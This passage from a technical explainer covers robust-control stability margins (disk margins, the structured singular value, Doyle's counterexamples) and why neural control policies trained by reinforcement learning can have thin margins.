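cos φ = (γ + 1/γ) / (γ_max + 1/γ_max).

If the actuator is 50% stronger than modelled, the phase change the loop is guaranteed to tolerate falls from 35° to 28°. A direct calculation for a slope of 6 gives an actual phase margin of 32°, so the guarantee is only slightly conservative. The crossover frequency rises to 5.9 rad/min, and the delay margin falls from 0.27 minutes to 0.094. An operator who knew only the original delay margin might accept a network delay of 0.2 minutes, which would make the loop unstable with this stronger actuator.

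Sampling reduces the disk margin, as it did the classical margins. α falls to 0.55 if the policy acts every 0.05 minutes, and to 0.40 if computing each action also takes one interval. An α of 0.40 guarantees stability only for gain factors from 0.67 to 1.50.

A balanced disk guarantees a gain margin g and a phase margin φ if α is at least the larger of 2(g − 1)/(g + 1) and 2 tan(φ/2). The usual rule of 6 dB and 45° therefore requires an α of at least 0.83. NASA's lecture slides *Multi-loop Disk Margins* (2025) use a weaker requirement of 6 dB and 37°, for which they give α as 1/3 instead of the correct 2/3. The four-unit loop meets the usual rule when gain and phase are tested separately, but narrowly fails even the weaker requirement when they are tested together.

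### Margins by frequency

Applying the formula at each frequency gives a curve α(ω) whose minimum is the disk margin. For the four-unit loop, α(ω) is 1.16 at the gain crossover of 3.9 rad/min and 0.72 at 8.4 rad/min, where the phase reaches −180°. The classical margins are measured at these two frequencies, and the minimum of α(ω), 0.64, lies between them.

The curve shows whether the margin is large enough at the frequencies where the model is least accurate. Seiler and colleagues plot it for a loop with a resonance near 10 rad/s. The margin is small in a wide band around crossover, as expected, and again near the resonance. An engineer who looked only around crossover could miss the second dip, which would matter if nobody had measured the resonance well.

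If the gain and phase errors are already known, for instance from comparing a measured actuator with its model, one can find the smallest disk that contains them and check that the loop's disk margin is at least as large.

### Building the worst perturbation

The disk margin comes with a specific factor that destabilizes the loop, so we can put that factor into the full simulation to see its effect. The calculation for the four-unit policy follows.

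1. At the critical frequency ω₀ = 6.98 rad/min, S = 1.89 + 0.73j.
2. The smallest destabilizing error is δ₀ = 1/(S − 0.5) = 0.565 − 0.295j, which has magnitude 0.64.
3. The corresponding factor is f₀ = (2 + δ₀)/(2 − δ₀) = 1.67 − 0.55j.

This is a gain increase of 76% together with 18° of lag, which at ω₀ corresponds to a delay of 0.045 minutes, or 2.7 seconds. So an actuator that is both 76% too strong and 2.7 seconds late puts the loop at its stability limit, although either error alone would leave it well within that limit.

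A simulation cannot multiply a signal by a complex number, but it can include a filter that has the right gain and phase at ω₀. Seiler and colleagues construct one from (s − β)/(s + β), which has a gain of 1 at every frequency and a phase that depends on β. When δ₀ has a negative imaginary part, as it does here, one writes it as −c e^(jφ), with φ between 0 and π, and sets

β = ω₀ tan(φ/2), δ(s) = −c (s − β)/(s + β).

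When the imaginary part is positive, both minus signs in front of c disappear. Since δ(s) has magnitude c at all frequencies, the resulting filter never leaves the edge of the disk. For the four-unit policy, c = 0.637 and β = 28.5, and the filter is

f(s) = (0.517s + 28.5)/(s + 14.7).

The filter goes between the policy and the actuator. Before running the nonlinear simulation, it makes sense to check the linear one, which should have a pair of poles at ±j6.98. MathWorks' *Disk Margin and Smallest Destabilizing Perturbation* does this check for the third-order loop, whose disk margin is 0.46. The worst perturbation there, a gain increase of 23% with 23° of lag, moves a pair of poles onto the imaginary axis at 1.96 rad/s. The loop could tolerate a gain factor of 3.6 alone or a lag of 29° alone. Seiler and colleagues also give the filter for this loop, but they misprint the denominator as s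 + 2.2024 when it should be s + 2.024.

In the nonlinear simulation at r = 0, a small disturbance should produce an oscillation of constant amplitude with a period of 0.90 minutes. If the oscillation clearly grows or decays, the linearization or the simulation contains a mistake. At other setpoints, the filter would shift the operating point because it multiplies constant signals by 1.94. At r = 2, for example, the resting error would move from 0.4 to 0.23. Applying the filter only to the action's deviation from its resting value, as in the earlier gain test, avoids this shift.

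The more informative runs use a smaller perturbation and a larger disturbance. With c at half its value, the filter lies well inside the disk, and the linear loop still has a gain margin of 1.47. But the policy becomes steeper once the error exceeds 0.5. In a sine-wave approximation of the oscillation, error swings larger than about ±0.77 grow until the actuator reaches its limits. The disk margin guarantees stability only for deviations small enough that the policy's slope stays at 4. Junnarkar and colleagues prove disk margins for the nonlinear network itself, which is a harder problem.

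### A satellite that passes every single-loop test

The earlier method for several actions, which tests one channel while the other loops stay closed, also works for disk margins. The result, a loop-at-a-time margin, can be far too optimistic. The standard counterexample, which goes back to a 1978 paper by John Doyle, is a satellite in the form of a cylinder spinning about its axis. Two torques control its rotation rates about the other two axes. Because the satellite spins, each rate drives the other:

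dω_x/dt = 10ω_y + u_x, dω_y/dt = −10ω_x + u_y.

The controller is

u_x = −ω_x − 10ω_y, u_y = 10ω_x − ω_y.

Its large terms cancel the coupling, so each rate decays independently with a time constant of one second. Cutting the loop at either torque gives a loop transfer function of 1/s. The gain margin is infinite, the phase margin is 90° and the balanced disk margin is 2, the largest possible value.

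MathWorks' *MIMO Stability Margins for Spinning Satellite* then makes the first actuator 10% weaker and the second 10% stronger. This moves one pole to +0.005, which makes the satellite unstable.

The equations show why. With gain factors f₁ and f₂ on the two torques, the closed loop is stable for positive factors exactly when

f₁f₂ + 100(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) > 0.

If either factor is 1, the second term is zero and the loop is stable for every positive value of the other. If the factors are 0.9 and 1.1, the left side is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the loop is unstable. The controller's large terms fully cancel the coupling only if both actuators have their nominal gains, and errors in opposite directions leave part of it in place. If both factors err in the same direction, the second term is positive and the loop stays stable.

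A short simulation could easily miss this instability. At a growth rate of 0.005 per second, a disturbance takes 139 seconds to double, while the loop's normal response lasts about five seconds.

### The joint margin and the structured singular value

The multi-loop disk margin is the largest α for which the loop stays stable when each channel has its own factor f_i, chosen independently from D(α, σ). For the satellite it is 0.0997, which allows independent gain factors from 0.905 to 1.105. If the sensors can err as well as the actuators, the margin drops to 0.0498. It is expected to fall by about half because errors at both ends of the plant add up. MathWorks advises doubling such a combined margin before comparing it with one for the actuators or sensors alone.

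The calculation extends the one for a single loop. With n channels, L is an n-by-n matrix and S = (I + L)⁻¹. Let

M = S + (σ − 1)/2 · I

and put the errors δ₁, …, δ_n on the diagonal of a matrix Δ, with zeros everywhere else. The loop reaches its stability limit when

det(I − MΔ) = 0

at some frequency. The structured singular value μ(M) is one over the size of the smallest Δ that satisfies this condition, where the size of Δ is its largest |δ_i|. The joint disk margin is then

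α = 1 / max μ(M(jω)).

With one channel, μ(M) is simply |M| and the earlier formula returns.

For two channels one can write out the determinant:

(1 − M₁₁δ₁)(1 − M₂₂δ₂) − M₁₂M₂₁δ₁δ₂ = 0.

A loop-at-a-time test sets one of the errors to zero, so the last term disappears. For the satellite at zero frequency, M₁₁ and M₂₂ are both −0.5, which gives the single-loop margins of 2, while M₁₂ is −10 and M₂₁ is 10. With δ₁ = −δ₂ = δ, the condition becomes 1 − 100.25δ² = 0, so errors of size 0.0999 in both loops are enough to destabilize the system. M₁₂ and M₂₁ contribute 100 of the 100.25, and the single-loop margins don't depend on them.

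For larger matrices, software computes upper and lower bounds on μ, because computing μ exactly is NP-hard in general (*Data-Driven Estimation of Structured Singular Values*, 2025). The upper bound starts from the largest singular value of M, which is the most that M can amplify any vector. This value alone is too pessimistic, because it allows errors that couple one channel to another. Replacing M with DMD⁻¹, where D is a diagonal matrix, rescales the channels. This does not change μ but can lower the largest singular value, so the software searches for the D that lowers it most. For the lower bound, the software searches for a Δ that destabilizes the loop. *A power method for the structured singular value*, by Packard, Fan and Doyle, describes an iteration for this search.

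An upper bound on μ gives a margin that is safe to rely on, while a lower bound gives a value the true margin cannot exceed. According to Helmersson's *Robust Multivariable Control*, the upper bound is typically about 15% from the true value. For disk margins the two bounds are often much closer. For example, the satellite's joint margin lies between 0.0997 and 0.0999.

Free software can also do these calculations. python-control's *control.disk_margins* computes single-loop and joint margins, but only at the frequencies the user supplies, so a coarse grid can miss a narrow resonance. *dkpy* (2025) builds on the same library and handles more general uncertainties. *Data-Driven Estimation of Structured Singular Values* describes how to estimate a lower bound on μ from experiments, without a model. This could help with a simulator that is hard to linearize, but a lower bound can only reveal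 a thin margin, not guarantee a good one.

### Why a trained policy needs the joint test

The joint test is unnecessary if M₁₂ or M₂₁ is zero at all frequencies. The last term of the two-channel determinant then vanishes, and the joint margin equals the smaller of the two single-loop margins, because no signal can leave through one channel and return through the other. This happens, for example, when two separate controllers each use one sensor and one actuator and the plant couples them in one direction at most.

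A neural policy rarely has this structure. In an ordinary network, every hidden unit receives every measurement and contributes to every action, so training will almost always leave a nonzero value in every entry of the policy Jacobian. The satellite controller is a simple case. Its Jacobian with respect to the two rates is

[ −1  −10 ; 10  −1 ],

and the off-diagonal entries are ten times the others. A network trained on an accurate simulator could well learn the same cancellation, since it makes both rates settle quickly and costs nothing while the simulated actuators are exact.

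Controllers with equally good single-loop margins can also differ widely in their joint margins. The *diskmargin* documentation uses the same satellite with a different controller, which subtracts twice the second feedback signal from the first. Each single-loop disk margin is still 2, but the joint margin is 0.375 instead of 0.0997, so the two gains can vary independently by a factor of up to 1.46 instead of 1.105. Comparing two trained policies only by their single-loop margins could therefore miss a large difference in how well they tolerate errors in several loops at once.

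A policy with one action also needs the joint test if it reads several sensors. The airframe from the earlier section has one fin and two sensors, and MathWorks obtains these balanced disk margins for it.

| Where the errors occur | α | Guaranteed gain factors | Guaranteed phase change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | 0.77 | 0.44 to 2.26 | 42° |
| Pitch-rate sensor only | 0.90 | 0.38 to 2.65 | 49° |
| Both sensors | 0.46 | 0.62 to 1.60 | 26° |

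The pitch-rate sensor alone appears to have the best margin of the three, but this margin halves when the other sensor can also have an error. The gain range at the fin is far narrower than the classical range of 0.16 to 17.7, because the classical range assumes no phase error.

For a policy that receives several past measurements, the number of channels is the number of physical sensors, not network inputs. Bøhn and colleagues' drone policy reads ten sets of measurements, but a gain error in one sensor affects all ten of its stored readings equally, so the sensor's disk belongs before the memory that stores them. Giving each stored reading its own disk would allow errors that cannot occur and make the margin look smaller than it is.

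### Policies that command another controller

Many policies send a setpoint to a faster conventional controller instead of driving an actuator directly. The quadcopter networks, for instance, command a rotation rate, which a real drone needs an inner loop to produce. NASA's slides cover such a cascade, with an inner-loop bandwidth of 30 rad/s and two versions of the outer loop.

| Outer-loop bandwidth | α, error in the inner plant | α, error in the outer plant | α, errors in both |
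|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rad/s | 1.23 | 1.25 | 0.84 |
| 15 rad/s | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

With the slow outer loop, every margin is comfortable, although the joint margin is a third lower than the others. With the faster outer loop, the single margins are still at or near the usual requirement, but the joint margin guarantees only 21° of phase. Training a policy for speed would tend to make its outer loop faster, and a simulator that replaces the inner loop with an instant response would not penalize this.

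### Choosing the errors to test

The joint margin depends on which errors the engineer allows. NASA notes that it tends to shrink as the number of channels grows, so large systems often cannot reach an α of 2/3 and engineers have to set a lower requirement based on experience with the plant. A policy with twenty actuators may have a small joint margin only because some very unlikely combination of twenty errors would destabilize it. The worst perturbation helps engineers judge how likely that combination is, since it shows the error required in each channel.

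Errors in the two loops sometimes have a common cause. If the satellite's two actuators share a power supply, a voltage drop weakens both torques by the same factor g. The stability condition becomes g² + 100(1 − g)² > 0, which holds for every positive g, so the satellite tolerates any such change. The joint margin of 0.0997 is correct for independent errors but much too small for this shared error.

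In other cases the joint disk margin is too optimistic, because it assumes that each error stays in its own channel. NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (𝜇)* (2025) gives a plant in which the first output responds to both inputs, and ten times as strongly to the second, while the second output responds only to the second input:

y₁ = (u₁ + 10u₂)/s, y₂ = u₂/s.

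Simple negative feedback connects each output to the input with the same number. The single-loop disk margins are 2 and the joint one is 1.996, as expected from the determinant when coupling runs in one direction only. But if 20% of the first command leaks into the second actuator with the opposite sign, perhaps because a thruster is misaligned, a signal can pass from the first channel to the second and back, and the loop oscillates indefinitely at 1 rad/s. When NASA's lecturers allow errors that couple the channels, the margin falls to 0.196. They leave the engineer to decide whether such coupling can occur in the real plant.

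Disks can also sit at points other than the actuators and sensors. Seiler and colleagues place one at the airframe's fin and two inside the plant model, on the vertical aerodynamic force and the pitching moment, because a model may get these quantities wrong. The joint margin for all three is 0.43, compared with 0.77 for the fin alone. Developers of a policy trained in simulation can likewise put disks on the parts of the simulator they trust least, such as a friction model or a fitted heat-transfer coefficient.

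## Why training for reward alone can leave thin margins

A policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward and still go unstable if its actuator is 1% stronger than the simulator assumed. The clearest evidence comes from linear-quadratic control, where the controller minimizes the average quadratic penalty on states and actions. Engineers can compute this optimum exactly, so poor training cannot explain its thin margins.

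### Full and partial measurement

The optimum is robust if the controller measures every state without noise. With one action and continuous time, the optimal loop's transfer function satisfies |1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency, so the maximum sensitivity Ms is at most 1. By the earlier formulas for Ms, the loop stays stable for gain factors from 1/2 to infinity and for phase changes up to 60°, although sampling weakens this guarantee.

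Few real controllers measure every state. The standard solution is to add a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy measurements and a model of the plant. The combination, called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, is optimal for a linear plant with Gaussian noise. In 1978 John Doyle, who also devised the satellite example, showed that LQG control has no guaranteed margins at all. His counterexample is the plant

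dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w, dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w, y = x₁ + v,

where the process noise w disturbs both states and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². If w has intensity n, the controller and the filter have the gains

k_c = 2 + √(4 + q) and k_f = 2 + √(4 + n),

and the loop becomes unstable once the plant's gain rises by a factor of

1 + 1/(k_c k_f).

For q = n = 1000 this limit is 1.0009. With both states measured and the same q, the loop would tolerate any gain factor above 0.06.

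The loop is so fragile because L(0) = −k_c k_f/(1 + k_c k_f), which is −0.9991 here, almost exactly the critical point, −1. Feedback around an unstable plant has to amplify disturbances at some frequencies, and this problem penalizes amplification very little at very low frequencies. When the plant is at rest, x₁ + x₂ = 0 unless w has a constant part, so a constant offset is penalized only through the small penalty on u. A constant w also has no effect on x₁, the only state the controller measures. The optimal controller therefore has a sensitivity of 1,136 at zero frequency, whereas engineers usually want the peak sensitivity over all frequencies to be below 2.

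Gentler weights do not solve the problem, because both gains are at least 4 whatever the values of q and n. The upper gain limit therefore cannot exceed 1 + 1/16, about 6% above the nominal gain.

### A policy search that ends near the fragile optimum

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether reinforcement learning has the same problem. They discretized Doyle's plant with a sampling interval of 0.1 seconds, set both the penalty and the noise variance to 1000, and searched for a policy that maximizes the negative of the LQG cost. The policy was a second-order linear system with four adjustable parameters. They started the search from 30,000 random points, took 100 gradient steps from each, and kept the best result.

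| | Optimal controller | Best policy found |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 137,300 | 148,800 |
| Stable gain factors | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 |
| Phase margin | 0.07° | 0.33° |
| Balanced disk margin α | 0.0007 | 0.009 |

Venkataraman and Seiler give the disk margin as m_d, the largest gain factor in the balanced disk. It converts to α through

m_d = (2 + α)/(2 − α).

Their values of 1.0007 and 1.009 give the α values in the last row of the table, both far below the usual minimum of 0.83.

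The policy's cost is within 8.3% of the optimum, but a 1.1% increase in actuator gain would destabilize the loop. The optimal controller tolerates an increase of only 0.07%, so in this example further training toward the optimum would reduce the gain margin.

The experiment was simplified in ways that limit what we can conclude from it about neural networks. The policies were low-order linear systems, and the search started from points in a box roughly centred on the optimal parameters. The search also computed the cost and its gradient exactly, by solving matrix equations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning estimates them from simulated runs. The experiment therefore shows where a successful search ends up, but not how often a network trained on noisy samples would reach the same point.

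Training on real hardware would not remove the risk. Venkataraman and Seiler point out that a policy trained on one robot could fail when that robot's dynamics drift, or when the manufacturer installs the policy on other robots of the same type.

Imitating an optimal controller can also leave thin margins. *Generalizable Output Feedback Optimal Control via Transformers Without Explicit State Estimation* (2026) trains one transformer to reproduce the LQG controllers of many different plants, and judges it by how close its cost comes to each plant's optimum. The paper notes that LQG control has no guaranteed margins. A perfect copy of an LQG controller would have the same margins as the original, even if they were thin.

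Fragile plants are also harder to learn to control. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on how far a linear controller learned from recorded data must fall short of optimal. For variants of Doyle's example, learning a near-optimal controller takes a great deal of data. Giving the controller a longer history of measurements, a common remedy in reinforcement learning, cannot overcome this limit. They write that the robust-control community has long known how much partial measurement complicates control, but that recent work on reinforcement learning largely ignores it.

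By contrast, when the policy measures the full state, reward and robustness can improve together. In *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026), a ReLU policy controls a plant with a single, measured state. When the policy starts with a small stability margin, training for reward quickly increases that margin.

But a policy that measures every state of the model may still not measure every state of the real plant, such as the extra lag in Svedlund and colleagues' servo motor. With a lag of 0.2 time units, the policy learned directly from data needed a rise time of 71.9 units to keep the required margins, compared with 2.15 for one designed on an estimated model. Low-pass filtering the states and actions made the learned policy much less sensitive to such lags, but it was still less robust than the model-based one.

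### Why more process noise made the margins worse

Training a policy under heavier disturbances may not make it more robust. In Doyle's example, as the process noise n grows, the filter gain k_f grows with it, because the filter relies more on its measurements when disturbances make its predictions less reliable. This moves L(0) even closer to −1, making the controller less robust.

Venkataraman and Seiler explain that process noise enters the loop from outside, while a model error changes the loop itself. With a linear policy, process noise makes the output vary more but cannot destabilize the loop. A policy with almost no margin can therefore get a high reward even in a very noisy simulator, as long as the simulated actuator has exactly its nominal gain.

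The result also depends on where the noise enters. If w acts only on x₂, as the action does, and q = 1, raising the noise intensity from 1 to a million widens the range of stable gain factors from 0.91–1.08 to 0.52–6.05. Control engineers use this effect in a method called loop transfer recovery. Adding gusts or vibration to a simulator may help if they act like actuator errors, but it is not a reliable substitute for varying the actuator's gain.

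In Doyle's original example, penalizing error more heavily shrinks the margins, as more noise does, because k_c grows with q. Reducing the penalty improves the margins a little, but Venkataraman and Seiler warn that adjusting a reward for robustness can be difficult or counterintuitive in more complex problems.

### Randomizing the gain at the plant input

Their remedy is to multiply the action by a random factor during training. The plant receives

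(1 + δ)u, with δ drawn uniformly from −b to b,

and the search maximizes the average reward over these factors as well as over the noise. Each time the trainer collects data, it draws a new δ. A plant with several inputs gets an independent factor for each, and the ranges can differ. The method needs no model, so it works on a simulator or on real hardware.

If δ stays constant during a run, a policy that is unstable for some of the factors produces growing errors in the runs that use them, which lowers its average reward. As in the injection tests, the runs must be long enough for slowly growing errors to show.

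Venkataraman and Seiler repeated the search on Doyle's example 20 times at each of five values of b from 0 to 0.4. The average disk margin rose with b, but so did the cost, which they measured without the random factor. Choosing b therefore means trading performance against margin.

The factor can also change at every time step. Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers (2019), in *Learning Robust Controllers for Linear Quadratic Systems with Multiplicative Noise*, explain the benefit with a loop that has one state,

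x_(t+1) = (a + δ_t) x_t,

where δ_t has mean zero and standard deviation s. At each step the average of x² changes by a factor of a² + s², so it dies away only if a² + s² is below 1. With s = 0.6, any policy that passes this test has |a| below 0.8, and it therefore tolerates a constant error of up to 0.2 in a. Noise added to the state from outside imposes no such limit, because the average of x² stays finite for every |a| below 1.

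Gravell and colleagues also prove that gradient-based training finds the best policy for linear plants with this kind of noise when the policy measures every state. The noise slows training and increases the amount of data needed. If the noise is too strong, no policy can keep the cost finite.

The range of factors matters too. With b = 0.4, training covers gains from 0.6 to 1.4, less than the usual 6 dB in either direction. Covering a doubled gain would take b = 1, but that range extends down to zero, which cuts the feedback and leaves an unstable plant uncontrolled. A range from 1/m to m, which Venkataraman and Seiler mention as an alternative, avoids this problem and covers 6 dB each way when m = 2.

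### A flexible structure

The second example is a simplified flexible aircraft, with a slow rigid motion at 1 rad/s and a lightly damped vibration at 10 rad/s. The optimal LQG controller has an m_d of 1.0091, or an α of 0.009. This controller is fourth-order, but the search covered only third-order policies, so none of them could reproduce it.

The restriction did not reliably prevent thin margins. Without the random factor, 25 repeated searches gave costs of 0.0075 to 0.0085, against an optimum of 0.0072. Their m_d ranged from 1.0131 to 1.31, which corresponds to an α of 0.013 to 0.27. The disk margins therefore differ by a factor of 20 among policies whose costs differ by at most 13%. A developer who trains several policies could compute α for each and choose the largest among those with similar costs, gaining a lot of margin while losing little reward. Even the policy with the largest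 margin is guaranteed to tolerate only gain factors from 0.76 to 1.31. Training with the random factor raised the margins further, again at a higher cost.

### The process with dead time

Optimizing for reward does not always make the gain margin thin. Suppose unit-intensity white noise disturbs the process from the four-unit example, and a proportional policy u = ke must minimize the variance of y. The best slope is about 3.5, which gives a variance of 0.220 and an upper gain margin of 2.4. This is slightly more robust than the slope of 4 used so far.

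A policy with memory can do better. It can predict the output 0.2 minutes ahead from the current measurement and its own past actions, then choose the action that cancels the predicted deviation. If actions cost nothing, this policy reaches the lowest possible variance, 0.165, and its loop transfer function is

L(s) = c e^(−0.2s)/(1 − c e^(−0.2s)), with c = e^(−0.2) = 0.82.

The loop has a gain margin of 2.2 and a phase margin of 75°, which easily meet the usual rule, but its delay margin is zero. The gain of L keeps returning to 1 at higher and higher frequencies, and at a high enough frequency even a tiny delay adds 75° of phase lag. Penalizing large actions makes the delay margin positive, though the margin can still be very short.

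Randomizing the gain between 0.6 and 1.4 would not reveal this weakness, because the loop is stable for every factor in that range. The simulator would also have to vary the dead time. Training should therefore randomize each kind of error that the real loop must tolerate.

### Evidence from deep policies

Robotics developers already vary masses, friction coefficients and other simulation parameters during training, a practice called domain randomization. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) points out that this optimizes average performance, whereas most robust-control methods optimize for the worst case. The resulting policy can be less cautious and still be stable with high probability, but a rare combination of parameters that destabilizes the loop may go unnoticed if training never samples it. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized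 LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) shows that, for linear plants, drawing new plants at every gradient step gives better and more consistent controllers than reusing a fixed set. Wider parameter ranges cover larger model errors, but *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they make learning harder and can make the policy more conservative.

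No published study seems to compare the gain, phase or disk margins of the same deep policy trained with and without such perturbations. Recent studies compare rewards or task success instead.

*GzDRL* (2026) compares two policies for balancing an inverted pendulum on a simulated quadrotor, one trained with fixed parameters and the other with mass, inertia and actuator time constants varied by up to 10%. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters, the first earned an average reward of 440 (standard deviation 176) and the second 643 (standard deviation 232). *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) varied four parameters of a cart-pole by 10% during training. Policies trained without this variation failed to swing the pole anywhere near upright on the real machine.

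Both results suggest that randomization improves robustness, but neither shows how much gain or delay error the policies tolerate. A failed swing-up may also be unrelated to the margin near upright, since the system may never reach that position.

Junnarkar and colleagues nearly make the missing comparison. They train networks for reward alone and one with a proved disk margin, but do not report the margins of the reward-only networks. Turchetta and colleagues did compare training for reward alone with training that had an estimated margin as a second objective, and they did so on hardware, but their controllers were linear with four gains.

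Developers have also deployed deep policies without computing a margin. Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, trained a network to hold mirrors steady at the LIGO observatory in Livingston, Louisiana. The network reduced control noise between 10 and 30 Hz by a factor of more than 30. During training, the team varied the strength of the seismic noise and shifted the frequency of the plant's unstable mode by up to 20%. Before deployment, they tested the policy in simulation with stronger noise, sudden disturbances and delays of up to 50 control steps, about 0.2 seconds. They write that their method offers no theoretical predictor of robustness, but they required the linear controllers they designed for comparison to have a disk margin of at least 1/2.

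A local margin for this network should be fairly easy to compute, because the team trained the network on a linear plant model, its activation functions have no kinks, and its only memory is a list of past measurements and actions. But it might not describe the running loop well, because the policy's response on the real instrument was clearly nonlinear above about 2.5 Hz, close to the unstable mode at about 2.3 Hz.

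## Where local margins mislead about a nonlinear policy

A local margin describes a loop that stays close to one operating point. The four-unit policy has a gain margin of 2.13 and a phase margin of 60° at both setpoints, 0 and 2. But if the setpoint jumps from 0 to 2 and nothing limits the actuator, the simulated loop diverges. The error swings to about −2.2, then +2.9, then −3.4, and keeps growing. The margins at both setpoints are correct for small deviations, but this jump is too large for them to apply.

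### What a local margin establishes

If the plant and policy are both smooth around an operating point and every closed-loop pole there is stable, then every deviation that starts within some region around the point dies out exponentially. For sampled loops with a smooth policy, Tariq and colleagues also prove the converse, so the goal is locally exponentially stable exactly when the spectral radius of the one-step matrix (the largest magnitude of its eigenvalues) is below 1. Any gain or delay inside the margin also leaves the loop locally exponentially stable, around the resting state of the changed loop. The theorem does not give the size of the region, which can shrink to almost nothing as the gain or delay approaches its limit.

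For policies that turn a body towards a goal, the region of attraction cannot include every orientation. For example, a continuous policy might turn a vehicle north from either side. It turns the vehicle one way just east of south and the other way just west of south, so at some heading in between it commands no turn. A vehicle with exactly that heading stays there, however good the margins at north are. Tariq and colleagues prove that a second resting state of this kind always exists for rotations in the plane and in space.

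They therefore estimate the region separately. They train another network to predict the sum of squared distances from the goal along the rest of the trajectory, which is finite only if the trajectory converges. States with a small enough predicted sum form the estimated region. When an actuator's gain changes, they recompute the region, because the old one may no longer be valid even if the goal is still stable.

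A local margin also requires a linearization, because a network has no transfer function to substitute for the controller K in a formula such as 1/(1 + PK).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* uses the ν-gap, a distance between two linear plants that runs from 0 to 1. If a linear controller's generalized stability margin on one plant exceeds the gap to another, the controller stabilizes both. The gap between the delay-free process and the same process with a 50-second delay is 0.63, and the paper repeats a "benchmark robustness quantity" of 0.79 from an earlier study. Although 0.79 exceeds the gap, the paper does not conclude that the trained policy tolerates the delay, because the stability guarantee requires a margin verified for the particular linear controller and plant. A justified linearization of the policy could supply such a margin, but the conclusion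 would then apply only to the linearized loop.

Local analysis can still predict how hardware behaves. Kumar and Barth tested this on their soft robot arm, which is 196 mm long and made of three air-filled bellows. They learned a linear model of the arm's transient motion from 500 seconds of data, combined it with a proportional-integral controller, and computed the spectral radius of the combined system. They then randomly perturbed the controller's gains and ran the arm around a circle once every ten seconds.

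| Typical proportional gain | Typical integral gain | Predicted spectral radius | Behaviour of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | below 1 | tracked the circle |
| 5 | 5 | close to 1 | oscillated |
| 10 | 1 | above 1 | diverged, and the team stopped the run |

The prediction was right in all three cases, but the controller was linear and only the model was learned. The experiment therefore supports linearizing a learned model but does not test linearizing a neural policy. Kumar and Barth show only representative runs and do not report how many gain settings they tried or how often the prediction failed. The results also do not show how accurately the method locates the boundary, because the proportional gain rises fivefold from the first row to the last. Kumar and Barth describe the test as local and warn that it may fail after large changes of operating point or as the material changes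 over time.

### Margins across the operating range

The policy's slope can change from one setpoint to the next, and the margins change with it.

| Setpoint r | Error at rest | Slope | Upper gain margin | Distance to the kink | Load change that moves the resting state to the kink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.13 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4 | 2.13 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2.4 | 0.48 | 4 | 2.13 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
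| 3 | 0.538 | 12 | unstable | 0.038 | 0.5 |

At r = 3 the slope of 12 is above the critical value of 8.50, so the loop is unstable. The closed-loop poles are 1.25 ± 9.07j, so a small disturbance doubles in about 0.55 minutes. As in the earlier example of a weakened actuator, the gentle part of the policy limits the growth, here to an error swing of about ±0.15. The output oscillates indefinitely around 2.49 by about 6%.

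An engineer who checked setpoints of 0, 1 and 2 would find the same comfortable margins each time and miss this. The remedy is to compute margins on a grid that covers the whole intended range of setpoints, loads and plant conditions. Each grid point has its own resting state, policy Jacobian and margins. Starting the solver from the solution at a neighbouring grid point saves time, but may miss other resting states.

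The report should give the worst margin and the conditions where it occurs. An average would be misleading because good margins at most setpoints do not help a plant that has to run at the bad one. The calculation is fast enough for fairly large grids. Ten values for each of four conditions give 10,000 points, and each point needs only a small root-finding problem and a frequency response or a set of eigenvalues. A grid can still miss a narrow unstable band, so it makes sense to add points wherever the slope changes sharply between neighbours.

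### Kinks near the operating point

At r = 2.4 the four-unit loop has the same margins as at r = 0, although the resting error is only 0.02 from the kink. A steady load w added to the process input changes the resting error as much as lowering the setpoint by w. A load of −0.1 therefore moves the resting error from 0.48 to the kink at 0.5, and a larger load in the same direction makes the loop unstable. The policy's resting action is 1.92, so a lasting loss of slightly more than 5% of that action destabilizes the loop. An actuator that becomes slightly more than 5% weaker has the same effect, because it shifts the resting state as described earlier.

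To expose the problem, one can measure the distance to the nearest kink. Xu and Tran note that their ReLU controller, once deployed without its random noise, is a piecewise affine function of its inputs, meaning that it consists of flat pieces joined at kinks. On the piece that contains the resting state x, the signal z_i entering each ReLU unit is a linear function of the inputs. The unit's kink lies where z_i = 0, at a distance of

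|z_i(x)| / ‖∇z_i(x)‖.

The smallest of these distances over all units is the exact distance to the edge of the piece. Automatic differentiation supplies the gradients. The inputs should first be rescaled so that a typical disturbance has size 1 in each, since otherwise the distance mixes units of measurement such as degrees and bars.

A wide network may have hundreds of kinks close to the resting state, most of which barely change the slope. The distance to the first kink then matters less than the distance at which the slope would make the loop unstable. One can look for such slopes by sampling points within the expected range of disturbances and computing the policy Jacobian at each. The same test works for smooth networks, which have no kinks but can change slope just as much. For example, the slope of the tanh unit from the first section fell from 5 to 0.13 within half a unit of input.

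If the resting state lies on a kink, one can compute the margin on each side and use the smaller one. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* does this for the plant x_(t+1) = a x_t + b u_t and a policy with slope K₁ on one side of zero and K₂ on the other. It defines the stability margin as the smaller of 1 − |a + bK₁| and 1 − |a + bK₂|. This test is sound for a system with one state, because a positive margin means that every step shrinks the state, whichever side of zero it is on.

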